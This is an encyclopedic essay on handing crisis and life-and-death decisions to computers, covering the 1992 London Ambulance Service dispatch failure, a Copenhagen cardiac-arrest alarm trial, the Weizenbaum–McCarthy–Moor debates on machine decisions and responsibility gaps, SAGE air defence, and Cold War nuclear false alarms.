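# Automated decisions in crises and matters of life and death, and whether they entrench existing institutions

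## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Since the 1950s computers have taken over parts of decisions that people used to make unaided. They track aircraft for air defence, warn of missile attack, propose military targets, rank patients in emergency medicine and check claims for welfare. Delegation here means giving a machine part or all of a decision that a person or body would otherwise make. A decision usually has several parts, and an institution hands over some and keeps others. Arguments about delegation often treat the decision instead as a single thing that either a human or a computer makes.

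Many of the disputed decisions arise in a crisis, meaning a situation with high stakes, little time, incomplete information and consequences that are hard to undo. A call for an ambulance is a small crisis. The caller may not know the exact address or what is wrong with the patient, minutes can matter, and an ambulance sent to one patient is unavailable to others.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In ambulance dispatch, the second stage ends with a proposal about which vehicle to send.

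South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes London's old control room, which had people at every stage. A call taker wrote the details on a form, found the location in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. A colleague at the other end checked for duplicate calls and passed each form to the allocator for that part of London. The allocator, who kept notes on where every vehicle was, picked an ambulance. A dispatcher then telephoned the station or had a radio operator call the crew. The whole process had a time limit of three minutes.

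A machine can take over any one of these stages without taking over the others. A computerised street index speeds up information gathering but makes no choices. Software that names the nearest free ambulance proposes which one to send. A data link that sends the address to a screen in the vehicle acts on the decision, even if a person chose the vehicle.

### Four arrangements

The role left to people also varies. At one end, people write a rule in advance and software applies it without anyone looking at the individual case first. The ambulance dispatch software that London introduced in 1992 used such a rule to route calls. If an ambulance could reach the patient within 11 minutes, the call taker could accept the software's proposal and send the ambulance. Otherwise, the call went to a human allocator.

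A risk score leaves more of the decision to the person who reads it. Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019), in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, built such a score from Swedish dispatch and ambulance records by training models to predict hospital admission, critical care and death within two days. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, then ran a randomised trial at two Swedish sites with low-priority patients when there were more patients than ambulances. For half of the patients, the dispatcher had a risk score to help decide who should get the first free ambulance. The score ranked the patients, but the dispatcher still had to decide how to act on the ranking.

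A recommendation that needs approval goes further than a score, because it names the action. The term "human in the loop" usually refers to this arrangement, in which a person must approve the machine's proposal before it takes effect. Scores and recommendations both count as decision support, since a person formally decides.

Finally, a system may act on its own, so that a person can only veto what it does. A dispatch system of this kind would send the nearest ambulance as soon as it had an address, and give the call taker a few seconds to cancel. On screen it might look much like an approval system, but if the call taker were distracted and did nothing, it would send whichever ambulance the software picked, whereas an approval system would send none.

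### The London Ambulance Service in 1992

On paper, London's 1992 system kept a human in the loop. In use it came closer to an automatic rule.

The service had strong reasons to automate. Only 64% of its responses arrived within 14 minutes, against a national standard of 95%, according to figures the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, gave in Parliament (Hansard, 1992). The managers who took over in 1990 saw computer dispatch as their main way to improve this. They wanted software that would propose an ambulance for most calls without an allocator, which no other British emergency service had attempted, and they wanted to introduce it in one step. In August 1991 they signed the main software contract for a system due the following January, although consultants had advised them that even an off-the-shelf product would take 19 months.

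The software was not finished by the January date. For most of 1992 the service ran parts of the system, generally with allocators still choosing the vehicles and with paper as a backup. At seven in the morning on 26 October, the service switched to the full design and stopped using paper records. Allocators moved to desks away from the radio operators, and staff used only the vehicles that the software proposed. The design depended on staff not questioning it. The inquiry team wrote that the system, which was making "potential life and death judgements", would have performed worse if staff had regularly second-guessed it.

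The software needed near-perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. Crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in a set order. Radio black spots, congested channels, wrong button presses and crews taking a different vehicle from the one assigned all caused errors in the records. Before 26 October allocators had caught many of these errors with paper notes and radio calls, but now they mostly could not. As calls built up, the software sent two ambulances to one incident, or passed over the closest vehicle because the records showed it as busy. With fewer vehicles apparently free, the software had to search further afield, and the calculation took longer. Each discrepancy produced a message for staff to resolve, unresolved messages produced more messages, and the lists scrolled off the top of the screen. Patients' families rang again to ask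 where the ambulance was, and the average wait for an answer peaked at around ten minutes. The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* described calls that disappeared and ambulances that took several hours to arrive.

Parasuraman and colleagues observed that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and London is a clear case. The service meant to automate the allocators' decisions, but it also removed their chance to correct errors, which had kept the information usable.

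The inquiry team (an ambulance chief executive, a computer auditor and a former conciliation officer) concluded that the computer had worked as its designers intended on 26 and 27 October, and that the design was at fault. The team also rejected the explanation that demand had been exceptional. On both days, crews carried fewer emergency patients than the October daily average, and much of the apparent surge was duplicate calls and people ringing back. Bottomley, who had told Parliament of a dramatic increase in calls, conceded in February 1993 that this was "not strictly accurate", as Hansard (1993) records.

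A true technical failure came on 4 November, after the service had gone back to letting people choose the vehicles. A programmer had left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance was sent. After three weeks the memory ran out, the system froze, and the backup did not take over. Staff returned to pen and paper with little disruption, partly because it was shortly after two in the morning. That makes the comparison with October unfair, but the crash still seems to have done less damage than the computer did in October, when it was working and chose the vehicles itself.

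People claimed at once that the October failure had killed patients. In the Commons on 28 October, one MP described a woman who waited 45 minutes for an ambulance after a heart attack and died after her husband drove her to hospital. Another raised a death from July, months before the full switch-over. The press reported perhaps 20 deaths, and a trade union said the untested computer had led directly to patients' deaths. The inquiry team replied that coroners' courts had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the service for a death in any of them. That count starts almost a year before the switch-over, so it is not a tally of deaths linked to the computer. Watts (1993), in *Ambulance chiefs face attack over computer failure*, had expected the team to report more than 20 coroners' cases since the breakdown itself, which probably added to the confusion. The long delays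 are well established, but nobody showed that a particular patient died because of them. The team left that question to the coroners, and the lack of a ruling against the service does not prove that no patient died because of a delay.

The team did not advise London to give up on computers. Everyone it consulted, staff included, thought the paper system inefficient. It advised the service to delegate one stage at a time:

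| Stage | Paper system | 26 October 1992 | Advice for the second phase of a new system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Call taker, map book, radio reports | Software, from tracking and crews' buttons | Software, once reliable |
| Proposing an ambulance | Allocator | Software | Allocator |
| Choosing | Allocator | Call taker accepts the proposal if within 11 minutes, otherwise allocator | Allocator |
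| Acting | Telephone or radio | Message to station or vehicle | Voice at first, then terminals |

Software would make proposals again only in a third phase, as suggestions to allocators. London did return to computer dispatch, and London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) covers the failure of a later system. By then the service received 1.6 million calls a year.

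### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

London's software went wrong largely because it had bad information. Software with good information still makes two kinds of errors: misses, when it fails to flag a real event, and false alarms, when it flags an event that isn't real.

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) measured both in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019. A machine-learning model analyzed emergency calls and estimated, second by second, the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. Once the estimate passed a decision threshold, the score above which the software treats a call as a cardiac arrest, the model could alert the dispatcher.

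Of the 169,049 calls that the model processed, 1,110 were confirmed arrests. That share, 0.7%, is the base rate, or how common arrests are before anyone sees an alarm or a score. The model caught 85.0% of the arrests and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other calls. Dispatchers caught 77.5% of the arrests and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the other calls. At these rates, 10,000 calls would include about 66 arrests. The model would find 56, miss 10 and raise roughly 258 false alarms, while dispatchers would find 51, miss 15 and raise about 40. More than four in five of the model's alarms would be false because the base rate is so low. If one call in ten were an arrest, nearly four in five of its alarms would be correct with the same error rates.

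If the control room lowers the threshold, every call that set off an alarm before still does, and some further calls do too. The extra alarms catch some arrests that would have been missed, but others are false. For a given model and set of calls, lowering the threshold can never add misses or remove false alarms, and raising it can never remove misses or add false alarms. A better model can reduce both kinds of error, but whoever runs it still has to decide how many of one to accept for fewer of the other.

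Part of that decision is arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability of an arrest, *M* the harm of a miss and *F* the harm of a false alarm. If the estimate of *p* is reliable, an alarm is worth raising when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*). Someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should set the threshold at 1%, and someone who thinks it is nine times as bad should set it at 10%. Data can show what tends to follow from each error, but not how much one patient's chance of rescue should weigh against delays for others. Whoever sets the threshold is making that value judgment, even if they think they are only adjusting a setting.

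In Copenhagen, acting on every alarm would have led to 54 more recognised arrests and 1,519 more ambulance dispatches, according to Blomberg and colleagues. That is about 28 ambulances for each extra arrest, and a 2.7% rise in total dispatches. A city with spare ambulances might accept this more readily than one where patients are already waiting. London's 11-minute limit was also a threshold. A higher limit would have sent more ambulances without an allocator's judgement, and the inquiry team thought the harm from wrong allocations would probably outweigh the time saved.

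In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers still made the decision and could ignore the model's alarms. The model missed fewer cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but showing them its alarms did not clearly improve their performance. They recognised 93.1% of arrests when they could see the alarms and 90.5% when the researchers hid them, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was designed to detect a difference of ten percentage points and ended up somewhat smaller than planned, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

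### Joseph Weizenbaum and three questions

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a computer scientist who became one of his field's best-known critics. His family fled Nazi Germany for the United States when he was a boy. In the 1950s he helped design an early computer system that processed cheques for the Bank of America, and in 1963 he joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. There he wrote ELIZA, a program published in 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed. He was shocked that people took the program seriously and confided in it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that a computer's ability to do a task does not mean it should do it. In an interview published as *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), he also called the computer a conservative force that had saved institutions from having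 to change. He said he had been having too much fun with the technical problems of the bank system to think of such a side effect.

His criticism leads to three questions: which decisions people may delegate and under which arrangement, whether more computing power can solve problems that are social in origin, and whether delegation preserves existing institutions. On the second, London's managers hoped that software would overcome bad industrial relations as well as slow response times, and the inquiry team called them "misguided or naive" for expecting a computer to change how people work. On the third, the managers expected the software to change the institution by ending the old practice of stations and crews deciding for themselves which ambulance to send, but some crews carried on with it.

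## Whether some decisions should never be made by machines

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that people ought not to give computers judicial decisions or psychiatric judgements, though he allowed that computers could make them and that some might even be correct. His objection applied even to accurate software, because a computer would decide "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In the same passage, which *Judging Computation* quotes at length, he called the relevant issues ethical rather than technological or mathematical.

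### The argument from a human life

His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some decisions, such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, need an understanding that people get from living a human life.
2. A computer does not live a human life, so it lacks this understanding however intelligent it becomes.
3. Correct results do not make up for the lack.
4. Therefore people ought not to delegate these decisions to computers, even if computers could make them well.

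Weizenbaum defended each of his premises. Readers often mistake the second for a claim that computers are stupid. In April 1976 he answered a hostile review by John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated from his book that he saw no limit to the intelligence a computer could in principle reach. But he argued that its intelligence would always be alien to ours "with respect to a certain range of human affairs", because it would learn about the world through different experiences from a person's.

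Weizenbaum also made a broader claim in the book, describing computer intelligence as alien to "any and all authentic human concerns". The philosopher Moor criticized this passage in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). The broader claim is hard to believe, since getting an ambulance to a sick person is a human concern and software can help with it. The narrower claim is more plausible, but it needs a way to tell which affairs fall within the range, and Weizenbaum mostly gave examples.

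The geneticist Lederberg (1976) disliked much of the book but found this part persuasive. He wrote that compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of having been human, of "having shared love", and that we should hold the people we trust for ethical leadership to the same standard. Applying this standard to people raises a problem for the first premise, because a judge may know very little about a defendant's life. If the premise requires shared experience, many human judges fail it. If it requires only that the judge be human, its defenders have to explain how a general experience of fear and loss improves the decision in a particular case.

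The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which can be supported in two ways. One is that the basis of a decision matters in itself. A defendant may want the right sentence, but also want it set by someone who knows what prison takes away and has weighed it. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, gives a modern version of this argument. It holds that a computer might store the fact that torture is wrong but cannot grasp the full weight of the reason not to torture, because it has never felt pain. On this view, a computer's decisions need not be morally worse than a person's, but they differ in kind, because someone harmed by a moral agent can say that the agent wronged them.

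The other argument concerns how delegation affects people. In his answer to McCarthy, Weizenbaum said that psychotherapy by machine would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. He compared this with surgery, where he said surgeons need psychological distance while cutting but should still remember that the patient is a whole person. He thought many surgeons forgot this. His claim about psychotherapy predicts a consequence, so evidence could count for or against it, but he presented it as a belief and a fear, without measurements.

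### Nobody responsible for "what the machine says"

Four years before the book, Weizenbaum made a separate argument that does not depend on computers lacking a human life. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) discussed systems such as those that selected targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games. Teams of programmers built these systems over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time anyone relied on the results. No person or small team then understood the whole system, so its decisions followed rules that nobody knew explicitly. The officials who used it believed they were still making policy. But he wrote, "No human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, and so nobody has a basis for challenging it.

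He contrasted these systems with Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. Unless there is a programming error, someone who rejects one of Mathlab's results is disagreeing with a specific mathematical theory and can argue about it. He also recalled that his father used to end arguments by saying "it is written". The son could at least read what was written, imagine the author, work out the author's values and disagree.

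Unlike the first argument, this one applies to any decision that comes from a system nobody understands, including decisions that need no special human insight, but not to software whose rules people can read. London's ambulance software failed badly, but the inquiry team could trace the failure to the software's design and to the managers who had pushed it through. Delegating decisions to software did not by itself remove responsibility in that case. Weizenbaum's argument depends largely on opacity, which he thought also made such systems almost impossible to change.

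Weizenbaum treated two complaints as one: that nobody can say why the machine decided as it did, and that nobody can fairly be blamed. Philosophers now call the second the responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. The gap arises when a machine's decision causes a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007), which deals with weapons that choose their own targets. He argued that if such a weapon did something that would be a war crime for a soldier, nobody could fairly be held responsible. Its programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose wrongly, and they do not control what it learns later. The commander ordered its use but did not pick the target and could not have predicted the choice. Blaming the machine makes little sense, because a thing that cannot suffer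 cannot be punished. Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires someone to answer for such deaths, and concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

Critics have attacked different steps of the argument. In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke argued that armies already share responsibility along a chain of command, and that the leaders who set the conditions for a weapon's use can answer for what it does. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued that the test should be whether the weapons would distribute risk fairly, not whether someone is responsible. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher argued that a responsibility gap can be welcome when every option is terrible, because it spares people some of the burden of choosing.

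Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, had already suggested a practical rule in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976). He wrote that a human is responsible for any act of a machine until we know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. The rule guarantees that someone will be held responsible, but Sparrow worries that this person may not deserve the blame.

How serious that worry is depends on what people know beforehand. A commander who knows that a weapon hits the wrong target one time in a hundred, and uses it anyway, has chosen to accept that rate. It seems fair to blame or excuse him for that choice. But he still cannot tell a family why the weapon selected their house. The replies to Sparrow therefore deal with blame fairly well, but do much less to answer Weizenbaum's complaint that there is nothing to argue with.

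### McCarthy's objections

McCarthy found five main points in Weizenbaum's book: that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans, that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do, that science has led people to a wrong view of life, that science is not the main source of knowledge, and that certain people and institutions are bad. Weizenbaum said that only the second, about tasks, was a main point of his.

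He rejected the first, because he had said that computers would be alien to us and had set no limit on their power. Two days later McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, offered the counter-example of deaf and blind people, many of whom come to understand the world much as others do, surprisingly, given how different their experiences are. This is a good objection to the idea that different experience must produce alien understanding. It is weaker against Lederberg's version of the premise, because a deaf and blind child still gets hungry, grows up among people who love them, and will die.

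McCarthy and Weizenbaum agreed that if something ought not to be done at all, neither a human nor a computer should do it. They disagreed about whether computers should provide psychotherapy. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a program that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders, and asked what patients lost in exchange. McCarthy preferred not to call lobotomy a cure if it destroys essential parts of the personality. He wanted therapy programs to be tested for benefits and side effects like any other medical treatment.

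This disagreement matters for delegation in general. McCarthy's method is to add whatever the critic says a machine would miss to the definition of success, then test again. This works well for harms that show up in patients, but Weizenbaum worried most about harm to a culture's picture of what a human being is, which a clinical trial would not detect. However, a harm that no test could ever detect is a weak reason to withhold a treatment from someone who is ill.

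The other points were a smaller part of the argument about delegation. Weizenbaum denied that there is any "correct" view of life, and said that science, like religion or politics, gives an impoverished picture when people treat it as the only legitimate view. To show that much reliable knowledge comes from outside science, he asked how McCarthy knew that his children were his own. McCarthy conceded that he had misstated his position. He revised it to say that science was the main reliable source of *general* knowledge, including knowledge of human behaviour, but he was not satisfied with this wording either. Weizenbaum also said he knew of very few bad people, and named Hitler and Himmler. He called the Department of Defense bad on the whole, which McCarthy disputed.

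Both men were bad-tempered in the dispute. McCarthy had tied the book to "new left" politics and to fights over appointments at MIT, and Weizenbaum called such tactics indecent. In practice their positions were closer than this suggests. McCarthy thought it premature to work on a computer psychotherapist at all, and knew of no program that he would support. But Weizenbaum needed to answer McCarthy's question about how to define "obscene" research and how a graduate student could be sure of avoiding it. That September Weizenbaum (1976) still stood by his published response, and complained that McCarthy seemed unwilling to modify his review or, as he preferred to put it, "correct" it.

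Kuipers took a position between them. He expected an enormous cultural gulf between people and any intelligent computer, and noted that social scientists can say a lot about how much culture a psychiatrist needs to share with a patient, or a judge with a defendant. On his view, a computer would be unsuitable for these jobs, but this is a technical judgement rather than a moral one. The distinction matters for the third premise. If a lack of human understanding always leads to worse results, a good enough test will detect it and no separate moral ban is necessary. But if the results are sometimes just as good without that understanding, Weizenbaum has to say what the person affected has lost.

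### Moor's case for testing

James Moor, who taught philosophy at Dartmouth College, worked out the empirical alternative more carefully than McCarthy did. He first asked whether computers decide anything. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and adjusted its scoring as it played more games. Moor thought this was a clear case of deciding, because the program examined the options and selected one. He answered the objection that people merely use computers to make decisions by saying that Americans use a president to make decisions too. He distinguished the ability to decide from the authority to decide, which people can grant to a computer.

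Moor then argued that a computer's competence at a given task is an empirical question. For most intellectual tasks, nobody yet knew whether computers would match humans. He used this point against both researchers who promised general machine intelligence soon and critics who ruled it out.

The evidence that matters depends on the task. When a decision is clearly right or wrong, as in betting on a horse, the record of results matters most, and a bettor who keeps winning has little need to explain how. When people disagree about which decision is right, as in choosing a career or grading essays, the record is unclear and the justifications matter more. Moor's medical example was MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It had over 200 rules and could show which of them led to its advice, so a doctor could check its reasoning on a case without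 knowing its overall record. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

This gave Moor an answer to Weizenbaum, whom he accused of confusing a lack of information with a lack of competence. A foreign doctor may judge an illness better than anyone who shares the patient's culture, and a computer that never has an infection may still be good at treating one. Moor also asked what Weizenbaum meant by the "bases" of a decision. If he meant a computer's internal workings, we routinely trust people without knowing theirs. If he meant the justifications it could give, a computer might one day offer outstanding ones, with detailed precedents or an improved theory of mental illness. That might never happen, but Weizenbaum had not shown it to be impossible.

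The infection example favours Moor, because knowing what a fever feels like probably adds little to the choice of an antibiotic. Sentencing and psychiatry are harder cases, and there his test relies on justifications. *What machines shouldn't do* (2025) objects that contemporary AI cannot supply the considerations behind an evaluation, so people have no way to assess the evaluation. MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that produced its advice. A system that learned from data may give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached the decision, so Moor's test is harder to pass than it looked in 1979.

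His next step was to consider three general bans and reject them all:

- **Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.** Moor agreed that choosing for ourselves has value, and that nobody needs a computer to decide which shoe to put on first. But if a computer's diagnoses and treatments saved many lives, he saw a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, even if people would have liked to keep the job.
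- **Computers should never make decisions that people make better.** Some work is so dangerous or tedious that sparing people from it may be worth a somewhat worse decision.
- **Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.** Suppose that computers drove cars far more safely than people, and that accidents soared whenever passengers took over. Then there would be a persuasive case for removing the override.

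The life-saving example is the hardest one for Weizenbaum. If a machine would make better decisions, refusing to use it means that some patients die who would have lived, even if nobody can name them in advance. Anyone who insists on a human decision has to explain why having a human decide is worth those deaths, and whether the patients would agree. Researchers have since found scores that make some predictions better than clinicians do, so the question is no longer hypothetical.

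Moor kept one prohibition: computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. By these he meant such things as promoting life and happiness, reducing suffering and seeking the truth. He reasoned that we judge every other decision by these goals and have nothing further to judge them by, and that we want computers to work for our ends. He expected us to lose little by the ban, since people rarely change their basic goals.

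He also argued that people have a continuing duty, whenever a computer decides, to ask what evidence shows it is competent and why using it serves their values better than leaving the decision to a human would. He warned that economic pressure would tempt them to stop asking. His example was a company announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only worked out which 20% of the staff have the least seniority.

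### Whether people can keep the values and delegate the rest

Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that people cannot keep to Moor's prohibition, because values are intertwined with the decisions that computers make. The emergency systems described earlier partly support her argument. In the Swedish risk score, severe pain would count as a bad outcome only if it led to admission, critical care or death, although relieving suffering is one of Moor's basic goals. The alarm threshold in Copenhagen set a priority among goals, a choice Moor said should stay with people.

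Moor could reply that people chose the outcomes and the threshold, and that the software only applied them. That seems right for these two systems, but it changes what his prohibition means. He thought of choosing values as a rare and separate decision, but it is part of designing almost any system that ranks or selects people. His rule then has to require that someone set the weights knowingly and be able to defend them.

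The reply is less convincing when a system learns its weights from past decisions. A program that imitates how doctors have assigned beds will absorb whatever priorities those doctors had, including ones they would be ashamed to write down. It may be more accurate to say that nobody chose these values than that the computer did. Johnson's objection makes a clean division of labour look unrealistic, but developers can still examine the priorities a program has absorbed, and a hospital can refuse to use the program if nobody will defend them.

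### Authority that people can take back

Moor's third ban concerned overriding a computer's decisions. Arthur Kuflik's *Computers in Control* (1999) helps with this by distinguishing a transfer of authority that people can revoke from an abdication. A reasonable person can defer to an expert, human or machine, who knows more. But they would be abdicating if they gave up responsibility for checking, at least from time to time, that the expert still deserves the deference, and for ending the arrangement if not.

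This need not conflict with Moor's driverless cars. A passenger might have no way to grab the wheel, but the public has not abdicated if a public authority reviews the accident figures every year and can order the cars off the road. The computer scientist Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, had set a stricter standard, under which a competent manager understands the basis of a program and stays able and willing to override it. Lederberg was closer to Kuflik. He thought some programs would grow too complex for anyone to fully understand, and that people should treat such a program as an experiment and trust it only on the evidence of experience.

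A right to take authority back from machines is of little use if nobody can still do the work. In 1992, London's ambulance service could go back to letting people choose the vehicles because its allocators had been doing that job until a few days earlier. Ten years later, many of them would have left or forgotten how to do it. Kuflik also warned that people become more prone to error when they rely on programs for so long that they lose touch with the experience behind the programs.

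### Withdrawing life support

Suppose a hospital has a system with a proven lower error rate than its doctors, and wants to let it decide when to withdraw life support from unconscious patients. Two very different mistakes are possible, and the error rate adds them together. Here are some invented figures for 1,000 patients:

| | Support withdrawn from someone who would have recovered | Support continued for someone who would not | All errors |
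| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| System A | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| System B | 10 | 40 | 50 |

System A has a much lower error rate than the doctors, but it ends the lives of ten more people who would have recovered. If a wrong withdrawal is *w* times as bad as a wrong continuation, the doctors' errors total 20*w* + 80 and System A's total 30*w* + 30. The doctors do better whenever *w* is greater than 5, and many people would put it far higher. Under Moor's rule, people have to settle on a value for *w* before they can use the error rate to compare System A with the doctors.

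System B makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, so it is better whatever the value of *w*. Even so, this would be hard to prove. A patient dies after doctors withdraw support whether or not the prognosis was right, so most wrong withdrawals can't be identified from hospital records. Researchers would have to learn from patients who stayed on support, who may differ from those who didn't. If the hospital does have the evidence, Moor's argument applies fully, because refusing System B would lose ten recoverable lives in every 1,000. McCarthy's approach leads to much the same conclusion, once tests of the system also cover side effects such as the distress of families.

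Weizenbaum would still refuse. He can greatly reduce the loss of life, since nothing in his premises stops a doctor from reading System B's prognosis before deciding. But if she often overrules the system, some of the ten lives are lost again. If she approves whatever it proposes, as people reviewing software often do, her part in the decision is mostly a formality.

The 1972 argument raises a different problem, which is what to tell the family. The ethicist interviewed in Discover's *This expert is looking to solve the technology ethics equation* points out that a doctor who cannot question a system has to trust the manufacturer's claims about its accuracy and safety. A hospital that has tested System B itself need not rely on those claims, and it can accept responsibility for using the system, which meets much of Sparrow's objection. But it may still be unable to give the family a reason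 specific to this patient. Danaher might answer, surely correctly, that some families would be relieved not to have to make the choice themselves.

On Kuflik's view, the hospital must be able to suspend the system and return decisions to its doctors, so they must keep practising how to make them. But suspending the system would not help patients who had already died. Periodic review can correct later decisions, but only a check before the hospital withdraws treatment can save that patient. This is a reason to require a check for each withdrawal that does not apply to choosing an antibiotic, for example.

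System B's record shows that it predicts recovery well, on some definition of recovery, but the hospital also wants it to make the decision. Patients disagree about whether survival with severe brain damage is worth having, and a correct prediction does not settle that question. So the evidence strongly supports using the system's prognosis but gives much weaker support for letting it decide alone. The ban is hardest to defend when a patient has already decided, for example by leaving written instructions to withdraw support if the chance of a specified recovery falls below 1%. The system would then be applying the patient's own values to a better estimate than the doctors could make, and a doctor who rejected that estimate only because it came from a machine would be more likely to act against the patient's wishes.

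## Speed as a reason to delegate: air defence and nuclear warning

Officers deciding whether bombers or missiles are on their way may have only minutes, while a doctor deciding whether to withdraw life support usually has hours or days. The oldest military argument for delegation rests on this shortage of time. Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, made the argument to the US Navy. In words that Weizenbaum later quoted in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Forrester held that "the internal communication speed of the human organization simply was not able to cope" with modern air warfare, whatever the supposed advantages of human judgement.

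The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An air attack develops faster than an organisation of people can pass reports up and orders down.
2. A good decision that arrives too late is useless.
3. A computer can produce an adequate decision in time.
4. Therefore the armed forces should delegate the decision, even if people would judge better with more time.

Forrester's argument doesn't depend on computers judging well, so examples of human skill don't refute it. It is weakest in the step from the first premise to the conclusion. He complained about slow communication, which a computer could fix by collecting and passing on information quickly while leaving the judgement to people. The first premise also depends on the weapons each side has built and how it plans to use them, and governments can change both.

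### What SAGE automated

The computer came from Forrester's own project. According to *Dr. Jay Forrester*, a 1994 interview by the Concord Oral History Program, the Navy asked for a flight trainer in 1944, and the work turned into Whirlwind, one of the first digital computers that could keep up with events as they happened. *Project Whirlwind* (Redmond and Smith, 1975) recounts how Whirlwind led to SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. The US Air Force opened the first SAGE centre in 1958 to defend North America against Soviet bombers.

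In the older system, radar operators telephoned aircraft positions to a control centre, where plotters marked them by hand on a large board. A controller then worked out a course and radioed it to a fighter pilot. SAGE changed most of these steps:

1. Equipment at each radar station turned the echoes into digital messages and sent them to a centre by telephone line.
2. The centre's computer combined reports from many radars and joined successive positions into tracks, each with a speed and heading.
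3. Operators compared the tracks with filed flight plans, with the computer's help, and decided which aircraft they could not account for.
4. An officer chose a fighter or an anti-aircraft missile for each hostile track, using the computer's calculations of which could reach it.
5. The computer worked out the interception course and updated it as the target moved. It could send the course by radio directly to the autopilot of some fighters.

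People therefore kept the two decisions that most needed judgement, whether an aircraft was hostile and whether to attack it. The computer took over most of the communication and arithmetic between those decisions. Forrester's first premise supports roughly this much delegation, but his conclusion would allow much more.

SAGE was reportedly available 99.8% of the time over about 25 years, even though it was built from vacuum tubes. But the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, before the first centre opened, and SAGE could not track or stop such missiles. Its centres were above ground and had little protection, so missiles could have destroyed them before any bombers arrived. The historian Paul Edwards, in *The Closed World* (1996), doubted that SAGE would have worked well even against bombers, partly because attackers could jam its radars.

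The air defence system kept some value because the Soviet Union still had bombers and the United States wanted to know who was flying in its airspace. Its last centres closed only in 1983. But the main threat was now missiles, which crossed the Arctic in about 30 minutes instead of the many hours a bomber took. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. There was no practical way to shoot most of these missiles down, so the United States now had to decide quickly whether to fire back before they landed.

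### Three false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him on board. Meanwhile, officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, none of which had detected a launch, and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack. Simulated attack data, meant for tests and training, had got into the live warning computer.

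The alarm of 3 June 1980 was less coherent. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The screens cleared and then showed land-based missiles, after which the Pentagon's display showed submarine missiles again. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. The sensors still showed nothing. Engineers traced the fault to a chip in a communications device. NORAD's computer constantly sent test messages in the same format as real warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos. The same fault caused another false alarm on 6 June.

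The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from a new satellite system that watched American missile fields. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty when the computer reported one launch and then four more, all at its highest confidence level. He told his superiors it was a false alarm and later gave several reasons: nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the ground radars had not picked anything up. However, the radars could not have detected the missiles for several more minutes, so the lack of a radar signal was weak evidence at first. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had probably registered on the satellites' sensors as the flames of rocket engines.

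Petrov did not have the authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the report or waited for the radars. Popular accounts that say he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war may therefore overstate his role. But his superiors would have had less time to decide, and US-Soviet relations were dreadful. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

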